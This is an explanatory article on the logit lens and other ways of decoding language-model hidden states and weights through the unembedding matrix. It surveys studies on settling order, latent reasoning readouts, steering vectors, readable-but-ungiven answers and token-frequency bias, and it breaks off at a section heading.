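# Reading Language Models Through Their Unembedding Matrix: What Decoded Tokens Show and How Stable They Are Across Prompts

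## What does it mean to decode a hidden state into tokens?

A language model processes text as hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. At the end of its computation, it multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token (a word or word fragment) it can produce. The logit lens is a technique that applies the same matrix to hidden states from the middle of the computation. Researchers read the highest-scoring tokens as a clue to what the model has computed so far.

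The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. It needs no labelled data or extra training, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. Much of its appeal is that anyone with a model's weights can therefore inspect any of its states immediately. Drawing conclusions from the decoded words is harder, and depends on how those words are produced.

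### From text to scores

A model first splits text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which this line of work began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each input token in a table. This vector is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest.

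A stack of layers then revises that vector. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, a step that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write as

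h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

where h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is attention's contribution and f_l is the feed-forward network's. The vector a model holds at one layer and one token position is its hidden state there. Because of the additions, a hidden state is a running sum: the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed up to that point. Researchers also call it the residual stream. Its length never changes.

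After the last layer, the model normalizes the final hidden state. It divides the vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a constant learned in training (GPT-2's version also subtracts the average and adds a second learned constant). The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which many papers call the LM head. W_U has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is as long as the hidden state. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its row with the normalized state, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

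The model computes a hidden state at each layer for every position in the text, not only the last. A ten-token prompt in a model with 48 layers therefore has 480 hidden states to decode.

### The lens and its origin

Written out, the logit lens is

softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

with h_l from any layer in place of the last. The normalization and the matrix are the model's own, and the method fits nothing to data. Its product is a token readout, the vocabulary ranked by score. People usually print only the first five, ten or twenty entries. Those entries, with their order ignored, are the top-k set.

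The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. The main demonstration ran the largest GPT-2 over the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at each layer and position. The tokens in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register. A decent guess usually formed somewhere in the middle layers and later layers refined it, so the distribution was often close to the final one long before the last layer. The intermediate guesses tended to be wrong in sensible ways. For example, after "model with 175", where the true continuation was "billion", the lens gave "million" before the model settled on a comma.

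GPT-2 uses one matrix both to look tokens up and to score them, so a hidden state that still held its input token in the original form should decode to that token. Oddly, this almost never happened. From the first layer on, the readouts looked like guesses about the output. The results were also odd for a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". At the second occurrence, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried some trace of the word all along.

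A follow-up found signs of such traces of the input token. In many cases the token still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257 but far too low to appear in a printed list of top tokens. From the start, nostalgebraist had expected something like this, and called the method a "lens" because it extracts some of what a state holds and presumably misses the rest.

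### Why it can work, and why it may not

The readouts made sense for two reasons. First, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, notes that all of a model's hidden states have the same dimensions, so W_U can be applied to any of them. Second, the final state equals the state at layer l plus all the later updates. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, show that setting the sum of those updates to zero turns the model's ordinary output formula into the logit lens. A readout therefore shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

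The remaining layers also affect the output. Curth and colleagues gave models short family stories and had them complete a sentence with the relation between two of the people. On stories with ten links, the lens ranked the right answer first in up to 50 percent of cases at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, but in 10 percent at the last layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because the prompts lacked the model's chat format.

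Sensible readouts also require intermediate states to use the same coordinates as final states, which training doesn't guarantee. Training fits the rows of W_U to final states, because those are the only states W_U receives when the model makes a prediction. The blogger nostalgebraist imagined a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, but in which each layer first rotates the vector and the output step undoes the rotations. This network loses no information, but applying GPT-2's W_U to its middle layers would produce meaningless tokens.

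Each layer adds its update to the hidden state, which makes a change of coordinates between layers less likely. A small update leaves the rest of the state in the coordinates it already had, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small updates over a few big ones. But this is only a tendency, and some models are exceptions. Rai and colleagues report unreliable readouts on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022. In more than half of BLOOM's earlier layers, the top token is often the input token, the reverse of the GPT-2 result. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the lens's failure at middle layers well documented, and *The Latin Substrate* uses the lens only on the last ten layers. The usual remedy is a fitted lens, which first transforms the state with a map estimated from a body of text.

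Some current models do not keep a single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that has several parallel streams at each position and uses learned matrices to mix them between layers. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this type with four streams, and they note that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not transfer directly. Anyone decoding tokens from such a model must first choose which stream, or which mixture of streams, to decode.

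### Other vectors, same matrix

W_U will multiply any vector of the right length, and researchers have gone well beyond hidden states. The running sum invites them to decode its parts. Leaving normalization aside,

W_U(h + o) = W_U h + W_U o

so the logits after an update o are the old logits plus the update's own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as direct logit attribution, which isolates what a single layer or attention head adds to the final score. Normalization spoils the exact equality, because the divisor depends on the whole state. The common workaround is to hold the divisor at the value it took in the full run. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name: the outputs of some attention heads decode to that name, while other heads push it down.

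We can also decode a model's weights with the unembedding matrix, without a prompt. A feed-forward network's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its second weight matrix, and the prompt determines only each vector's coefficient. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) sampled ten of these vectors from each layer of GPT-2 and asked graduate students to look for common themes in each vector's top 30 tokens. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Overall, 37 percent of the tokens fitted a theme.

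For comparison, 16 percent of the tokens fitted a theme when the vectors were random with the same mean and spread as the real ones, so some of the pattern in a readout can appear without any learned content in the vector. Themes of meaning were less likely to appear by chance, covering 24.9 percent of the tokens for real vectors and 4 percent for random ones. Geva and colleagues also decoded whole feed-forward outputs, which were harder to interpret than the individual vectors they sum. The tokens decoded from a sum need not resemble those decoded from its terms, and themes covered only 11.8 percent of the tokens when stopwords and punctuation were excluded.

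More recently, *DV-Lens* (2026) has used readouts of weight columns to compare how whole models are organized. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead decodes the difference between a model's hidden states before and after extra training on a narrow subject, taken at the first few tokens of random text. An automated investigator then tries to infer the subject, partly from the decoded tokens.

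Readouts of weight columns and difference vectors lack the counterfactual meaning that a hidden state's readout has, because the model never passes these vectors through its output step on their own. The token list for such a vector shows which rows of W_U point in a similar direction, and any further interpretation needs a separate argument.

### What a top-k list leaves out

A toy example shows what decoding loses. It has a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states with two coordinates, and it ignores normalization. Rome's logit for the state (2, 1) is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

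| Token | Row of W_U | Logit for state (2, 1) | Logit for state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Rome | (0.8, 0.5) | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| the | (0.9, 0.9) | 2.7 | 0.9 |

With k = 2, the top-k set goes from {the, Rome} to {Paris, Rome}. Paris enters the set because the logits of competing tokens fell. Its own logit is 2 in both states, and the one coordinate its row responds to did not change. A person comparing only the two lists would naturally say that Paris had appeared in the second state. Probabilities have the same problem, since the softmax gives Paris 24 percent in the first state and 57 percent in the second on the same logit.

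The first set also doesn't show that Rome scored only 0.1 higher than Paris. If the second coordinate had been 0.7 instead of 1, Rome would have scored 1.95 and the set would have been {the, Paris}. Any measure of overlap between sets is therefore sensitive to small changes in scores near the cut-off.

The exact sizes of a real model's logits contain a good deal of information about its input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models that accept images a scene of coloured shapes and asked whether it contained a certain object. They then trained simple classifiers to recover facts about the scene from the final logits behind the one-word answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier trained on the best hidden state identified the object's colour with 85 percent accuracy, against 12 percent by chance. Accuracy was 14 percent using only the top two logits,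 in effect those for "Yes" and "No", but 84 percent using the logits of some 30 to 40 tokens.

That group of tokens was the same for every image, so the classifier got all its information from their scores. When Fedzechkina and colleagues kept only the 20 highest logits of each answer, as many commercial interfaces do, accuracy on colour never rose above 48 percent. The top 20 tokens without their scores would contain even less information.

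No single token expresses some concepts. "Colosseum" has no row of its own in Llama's W_U, so at best one of its fragments can rank high, and fragments are ambiguous. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a participant wrote a prompt that paired male and female roles and ended with "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, and the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". Curth and colleagues left relations such as mother-in-law out of their family stories because most models split them into several tokens. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) are recent attempts to build readouts for whole concepts.

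Part of a state may match no token. If the toy states had a third coordinate and every row of W_U had a zero there, the states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) would produce identical logits, although a later layer could easily process them differently. Real unembedding matrices have far more rows than columns and may have no direction that leaves the logits exactly unchanged, but some directions come close. Rai and colleagues describe work by Cancedda (2024), who decomposed W_U into directions ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. A logit-lens readout mostly reflects the strong directions and fails to capture what lies along the others.

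Tokens' logits also depend on each other. The smallest GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from a hidden state of 768 numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently, and those of tokens with similar rows in the unembedding matrix rise and fall together. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) relates this to the "softmax bottleneck", the limit on possible output distributions when the hidden state has fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens. Ten related words in a decoded list may therefore be only one piece of evidence about the hidden state.

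### Three claims a list can suggest

A reader can take a list of decoded tokens to mean that the hidden state scores those tokens highly, that the layer represents that content, or that the model uses it. An example from Lincroft and colleagues shows how these claims differ. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 hidden state at the token "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

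Decoding the state gives "France" a higher score than "Paris". Anyone with the weights can check this calculation, and the result holds whatever the state turns out to mean.

A single hidden state from one prompt cannot show that layer 20 represents France or the locations of landmarks, because those are claims about how the layer behaves across prompts. A researcher would need to know which tokens recur on other prompts about the tower, and whether the same tokens also appear on prompts about unrelated subjects.

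A readout alone can't show whether the model uses the information it decodes, because that is a causal question. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) classes lenses as observational decoders, which do not by themselves establish mechanisms. Lincroft and colleagues explain that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never ranks high. Their copying experiment provides causal evidence, because transplanting the state was enough to change the answer. But it copied the whole vector, and the new answer was the third token on the list. The change could have come from the part of the state that aligns with "Paris" or from another part that has little effect on the logits computed with W_U.

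## What have token readouts shown, and do interventions bear it out?

Researchers mostly use token readouts to follow a model's prediction from layer to layer, and sometimes to look for reasoning steps that the model never writes down. They have found clear patterns in both cases, but some come partly from the lens or from how rankings behave in general. Experiments that change the hidden states help show how much of a pattern comes from the model itself.

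### The order in which top tokens settle

The top token in a logit-lens readout often stops changing well before the last layer. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2025) also tracks the lower-ranked tokens. It defines a settling layer for each place in the ranking, the earliest layer from which the same token stays in that place through the last layer. In one example from GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

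Across 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles, the top-ranked token settled earliest on average, followed by the second, and so on down to the fifth. Lioubashevski and colleagues call the agreement with a perfectly ordered sequence moderate, so this is a tendency with many exceptions. They also found the same tendency in an image classifier and, down to third place, in the speech model Whisper-large. They propose that the model works through separate tasks, fixing the first token before switching to the second. A simple classifier could identify from a hidden state which rank would settle next with 91 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent by chance.

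The order also appeared, down to fourth place, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, where the classifier reached 86 percent accuracy against 33 percent by chance. An untrained network has not learned to choose tokens, so settling in rank order isn't by itself evidence of a learned procedure. Lioubashevski and colleagues attribute the order to the transformer architecture, but it may occur in any ranking that changes gradually. When a new token takes first place, the old leader usually drops to second, so both places change at the same layer. Second place can also change alone, when the third-ranked token moves up, so it will rarely settle before first.

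Lioubashevski and colleagues also intervened on pairs of positions in one text where the model made the same prediction but the prediction settled at different layers. For example, GPT2-XL's prediction of "artist" settled at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When they copied the layer 25 state from "wanted" into the next layer of the run at "the", the prediction settled at layer 26. Copying states from before the settling layer almost never had this effect. They take this as evidence of a switch inside the state. But copying a whole state gives the remaining layers nearly the same input as they had at the original position, so the prediction should settle at about the same layer as it did there, with or without a switch.

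Early settling is still a sign of a better prediction. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, the second token was right 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent if it had not settled before the last layer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) continues to use this measure, computing a settling depth for every token a model generates.

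### Early guesses and later refinement

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to study the layers before a prediction settles in four models reading the beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs. The tuned lens learns a map for each layer to make its readout match the model's final prediction. At the first of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers, more than 75 percent of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third at the final layer. Later layers replaced almost 80 percent of these common first guesses and nearly all of the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine", meaning that early layers lack context and produce common words, which deeper layers replace with words that fit.

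The plain logit lens gives the opposite result on the same early states, with most of its top tokens falling outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues think the logit lens fails there, but they also checked whether the tuned lens itself creates the pattern it shows. Each token's average probability under the tuned lens matched its average at the final layer. They then trained a new lens in which the token "the" counted a thousand times less than usual, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers.

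These checks make it unlikely that the training loss simply overweights common tokens, but they don't rule out another explanation. A lens that could extract nothing from an early state would do best by giving the model's average output every time. Its top token would always be a very common one, and its average probabilities would exactly match the final layer's. The pattern is therefore good evidence that early states contain little that a linear map can turn into the final prediction, but much weaker evidence that early layers actively promote common words.

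The same doubt applies to a finding about word types. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the readout around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives got there closer to layer 20. The lens itself could produce this difference, because a lens that defaults to common words will be right early whenever the final token is a common word.

The results on factual answers are harder to explain that way. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. This makes sense, because "New York" in the prompt leaves few options for the next word. When the models recalled a wrong fact, later tokens still tended to reach the top rank at earlier layers, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than single-token ones.

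Gupta and colleagues' best evidence comes from questions with fixed options. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the letters A to D rose to the top of the readout within roughly the first half of the model, and their order kept changing after that. To test this without a lens, the researchers copied the state from a run on a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

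The same calculation worked for GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B but failed for Llama3-8B. In that model's middle layers, "neutral" was among the top tokens on the sentiment task, although it wasn't an option, and this made the lens's token-based estimate of the layer too late. The patching result still held for Llama3-8B.

Readouts can also suggest where an instruction takes effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) traces the probability of a word that the prompt tells a 28-layer model to avoid. The probability was near zero through layer 21 in every run. It then peaked around layer 25 and fell in runs where the model avoided the word, but kept rising in runs where the model used it. Without the instruction, the readouts for the two groups of prompts were almost identical. This suggests that the instruction takes effect in the last few layers, although the near-zero values before layer 22 could also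 mean that the logit lens can't decode the earlier layers.

### Reading reasoning that models do not write down

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without producing text. Two designs, Coconut and CODI, feed the final hidden state at one position back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model would first turn it into a token. Researchers call these states latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested both designs on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent tokens per question.

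The first test of whether the models needed their latent tokens was to cut the latent sequence short and force an answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answer almost never changed, even with no latent tokens at all. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves such puzzles by using its latent tokens to search many paths in parallel. If the model gives the same answer without those tokens, a search decoded from them does not explain its success.

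On school maths problems, the answers did depend on the latent tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded each latent token with the unembedding matrix and searched the top ten tokens for the steps of a known solution. In one problem, the task is to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

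The lists of decoded tokens contained a complete solution for 65 percent of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly. This rose to 93 percent when numbers from the question could stand in for operands missing from the lists. The other three models reached 65 to 71 percent on this looser count but only 8 to 17 percent on the strict one, because their latent tokens mostly decoded to results and not to operands. The same lists contained a solution to at least one of five other problems in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, so they do not hold so many numbers that any solution would fit. When the models answered incorrectly, the lists contained a correct solution in 24 to 36 percent of cases on the looser count.

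Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed one number in a problem and checked whether the decoded result moved to the new correct value. In GPT-2 Coconut, they could confirm a whole chain of steps for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67 percent when each had to pass all three. The decoded numbers clearly follow the content of the problem, but they call this evidence correlational, and it doesn't establish that the model computes its answer from those numbers. They also trained four models that could answer the maths problems either with latent tokens or directly. Latent tokens raised accuracy by at most 5.9 percentage points, and two models did slightly better without them, which is a further reason for caution.

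Coconut and CODI were trained using written solutions, which may be why their states are so readable. Huginn-3.5B, a different kind of model, passes its state repeatedly through the same four blocks, R1 to R4, and then through two final blocks called the coda. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded its states on simple arithmetic with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs the state through the coda before applying W_U. The table shows the top five tokens for one state after R1 and one after R4.

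| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

A researcher using only the logit lens would conclude that numbers vanish at R4 and return one block later, while one using only the coda lens would conclude that they appear only at R4. Across 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top-five tokens at R4 were numbers or signs, compared with almost none at R1 and R2. In normal use the coda receives only the output of R4, which probably explains why the coda lens works there and fails elsewhere.

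Lu and colleagues then looked for step-by-step reasoning, using only the best block for each lens. They took 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should have risen in the ranking before 7. Instead, both rose together within the first few passes, and the final answer mostly ranked higher. Consistent with this, going from 4 passes to 32 raised accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems only from 3.1 to 4.9 percent, while letting the model write out its reasoning gave 24.9 percent. Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden reasoning that their lenses miss.

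### What an intervention can establish

In an intervention, interpretability researchers change something in a model's run and measure the effect on the output. This lets them test what causes the output, which they can't do with a token list alone. They mainly use three kinds of intervention.

Patching, the method used in the Eiffel Tower example, copies a hidden state or one component's output from one run (the donor) into another. If the model's final output then follows the donor run's, some part of the copied vector was enough to cause the change. Patching from an unrelated prompt is a useful control, since almost any disturbance can change an answer.

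Ablation removes part of the model's computation, such as the part of a state that lies along one direction. If the answer's score falls, the score depended on that part in this run. The control is to remove a part of the same size along a random direction. If the score doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because later layers may make up for the loss.

Steering adds a vector to the model's state. If the behaviour then appears, the vector is enough to produce it. This doesn't prove that the model normally works this way, because it may never produce that vector by itself.

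The components where a behaviour is most visible in decoded tokens are not always the ones where an intervention works best. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* reports this for Llama-3.3-70B, using a set of 482 fitted lenses that covers attention and feed-forward outputs as well as the residual stream.

### Vectors that work but decode to nonsense

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tests steering with function vectors, which are meant to capture a task such as "give the opposite". Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens couldn't find the answer. To make each vector, Nadaf took hidden states at the last token of 15 prompts, each containing five worked examples, and subtracted the average state for the same 15 questions without examples. Nadaf then added the vector to the hidden states of new questions without examples, tried different layers and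 strengths, and kept the best result.

The twelve tasks included antonyms, capitals, past tenses, Spanish translations and the first letter of a word. Each task had eight templates in four styles. The templates for capitals included "The capital of {X} is", "capital({X}) =", "What is the capital of {X}?" and "Capital city identification: {X} has capital". The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

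The most convincing result is that a vector can have a reliable effect across prompts even when its token readout is meaningless. Several vectors produced the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, yet their 50 highest-scoring tokens were fragments like "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, only 0.3 to 3.5 percent of those tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. The effect was also fairly stable across wordings. On base Llama, antonym vectors scored 74 percent both on their own template and on the others, while capital vectors dropped from 67 to 63 percent and translation vectors from 83 to 66 percent.

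Nadaf's main comparison is less secure. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, he checked whether steering succeeded more than 10 percent of the time, and whether the lens, at its best layer, placed the right answer in its top ten more than 10 percent of the time. Both passed in 58 cases, only steering in 10, only the lens in 3, and neither in 1. The most striking case was the capitals task on base Llama, where steering reached 88 percent with the best template and 66.5 percent on average, while the lens never got above 5.6 percent.

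However, Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector, in which base Llama gave the right capital only 8 percent of the time, so he was mostly testing for answers the model would not give. He also decoded the steered runs. Steering on object colours raised the lens's success from 1.2 to 91.8 percent in Mistral's instruction-tuned version, but for capitals on base Llama it stayed below 8 percent.

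That last figure is odd, because at the final layer the lens gives the model's own scores for the next token. If the steered model had answered "Paris" as its first token, "Paris" would have had the highest score. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens. Perhaps the capital usually came after some other token, in which case part of the gap comes from measuring the two results differently.

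He also tested whether the lens failed only because middle layers use different coordinates. His version of the tuned lens rescales and shifts each coordinate separately to bring a state closer to the final one. It made the answer readable in 1 of 14 cases. This check lists 14 cases of steering without decoding, while the main comparison lists 10. But his version can't undo a rotation between layers, which the usual tuned lens could do with its full matrix.

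A more flexible decoder found more than the logit lens did. Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the state, and a second one on shuffled answers to measure how well such a network could do by exploiting shortcuts. By this test, the answer was present in 5 of the 10 cases. On first letters in Gemma's instruction-tuned version, the network had the right letter in its top ten 91 percent of the time, against 35 percent for the shuffled control and 8 percent for the logit lens. On object colours, it scored above 80 percent in every model, but so did the control, because there are few common colours to guess from. Without the control, he would have counted six false positives.

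Half of the apparent absences were therefore failures of the lens. In the other five cases, nobody has found the answer in the unsteered state, and it may not be there until steering causes the later layers to compute it. Nadaf reads the function vector as an instruction rather than an answer, which fits its effect in early layers. He also cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that steering can act through normally dormant pathways.

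### Answers that are readable but not given

In the opposite case, a lens can find an answer that the model does not give. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such answers in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions from the public dataset PopQA after three worked examples. They counted a failure when the model's highest-scoring token, among those containing a letter or digit, was not the first token of the correct answer. The models each failed on 358 to 426 of the 500 questions.

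A correct answer could rank fairly high just because it is the right type of thing, as any city might when the question is where someone was born. Ruscio and Thompson therefore compared each correct answer with up to eight decoys, the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. They called an answer readable if its best score between 40 and 90 percent of the way through the model was higher than every decoy's best score.

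They used three readers. The first was the logit lens. The second, the "tuned" reader, was a linear map fitted on 1,500 other questions to predict the final state from an earlier one. The third was a probe trained to tell correct answers from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as correct in each training question.

| Reader | Failures with a readable answer, eight models | Llama-3.1-8B |
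|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% | 36% |
| Tuned reader | 33–43% | 42% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% | 30% |
| Probe with random labels | 10–15% | 13% |
| First three readers together | 10–16% | 13% |

The control scored close to the 11 percent expected from a random choice among nine candidates, and the trained probe scored well above that in every model. So in a fair share of failures, the middle layers contain something that favours the right answer over others of its type.

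The readers agreed much more closely on how many failed questions had a readable answer than on which ones did. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 358 questions. The logit lens found a readable answer in 129 of them and the tuned reader in 152, but only about 90 questions were in both sets. This gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.47, the number of questions found by both readers divided by the number found by at least one. Across the eight models, the overlap between the logit lens and the tuned reader ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, and between the logit lens and the probe from 0.25 to 0.35. All three readers found an answer in 13 percent of Llama's failures, which is more than the 5 percent expected if they were unrelated but less than half the share found by any one reader. A claim that a model "had" a particular answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of reader.

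The lens can also be computed incorrectly. In an earlier version of their study, Ruscio and Thompson normalized the final state twice, because common software returns it already normalized. The resulting top token matched the model's real one on only 16 to 88 percent of test prompts, depending on the model. They have since withdrawn a conclusion about differences between model families. Comparing the last layer's readout with the model's actual output catches this mistake, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports doing this comparison for every prompt.

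Ruscio and Thompson next edited the final state, setting its component along the correct answer's row of W_U to a level typical of questions the model got right. This made the answer's first token the top-ranked token in 83 to 92 percent of failures, compared with less than 1 percent for a random change of the same size. The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the experimenter has to know the answer, and raising a token's logit far enough will always put it ahead of any rival whose logit doesn't rise with it. When the models continued generating, only 31 to 38 percent of the full answers were correct.

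An answer's readability in the middle layers is a poor guide to how close the model came to giving it. Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one in which the correct answer trailed by a similar amount. When readability was measured with the logit lens, the edit repaired the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in five. If the readable answers had been closer to being given, those failures should have been easier to repair.

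They also found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model in which the model answered a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for instance with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". They copied the state from three-quarters of the way through the layers in the successful run into the failing run, then let the remaining layers run. The correct first token ranked first in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the copied state came from a different question. The later layers could evidently use the information, and the prompt's format had affected how much of it reached them.

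Ruscio and Thompson examined cases where the model failed even though the lens could read the answer. They removed the direction that made the answer readable, at the layer where it was strongest. The answer's final score fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits relative to its main rival, while removing a random direction changed the gap by less than 0.1 logits. The models seem to have been using the information the lens decoded in these cases, but it was too weak to decide the output. Ruscio and Thompson treat this result as provisional because their code matched records by question text and may have mixed up records with the same question.

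## What does the unembedding matrix contribute, whatever the prompt?

Some tokens rank high in a readout because of the decoder rather than the hidden state. The logit lens uses the same final normalization and unembedding matrix for every prompt and layer, so any advantage they give a token can appear in any readout. Researchers can measure part of this effect from the weights alone. They also decode the weights themselves, which gives lists of tokens that don't depend on a prompt.

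### A fixed term in every logit

GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a learned vector b, its bias. Each token's logit is therefore the sum of two terms:

logit(t) = w_t · z + w_t · b

Here w_t is the token's row of W_U, and z is the hidden state after centring and rescaling but before the bias. The first term changes with the prompt, while the second is fixed. The invented figures below show the effect of a large fixed term.

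| Token | Fixed term | First prompt's term | First logit | Second prompt's term | Second logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| of | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cheese | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |

Both prompts give the top-2 set {the, of}, so their Jaccard overlap is 1. The terms that depend on the prompt are quite different, with "Paris" highest on the first prompt and "cheese" on the second, but neither word is in the top 2.

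In real models, the fixed term favours common tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, averaged GPT-2's predictions over 5,000 web texts, with and without b. Removing b made rare tokens more likely and common tokens less likely. In the smallest GPT-2, it raised the divergence between the average prediction and the word frequencies of the training text from 0.14 to 0.83, where zero is a perfect match. The fixed terms also ranked the vocabulary roughly by word frequency, with a correlation of 0.78. After the model was trained further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation between the fixed terms and the word frequencies of those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

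The effect was much weaker in the two largest GPT-2 models, where removing b raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17. Llama and Qwen models have no such bias, because their final normalization only rescales the state. The fixed term therefore can't explain common tokens in their readouts.

Common tokens still appear often in the final predictions of these newer models. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) gave five models 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and recorded the ten most likely next tokens after each passage. For every model and collection, at least one token was in the top ten for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 passages. The most frequent tokens included the comma, the line break, "the" and "and".

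But these repeated predictions are mostly reasonable guesses. On one collection, Pythia-6.9B's first choice was correct 39 percent of the time when it was one of these recurring tokens, and 28 percent of the time when it wasn't. How often a token recurred also depended on the kind of text. For that collection, the counts correlated at 0.71 with the collection's own word frequencies, but at only 0.25 with those of a collection of books. A common word can therefore recur across prompts because it is a reasonable continuation of each, so its presence on a list doesn't prove that the decoder is the cause.

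### Row lengths and shared offsets

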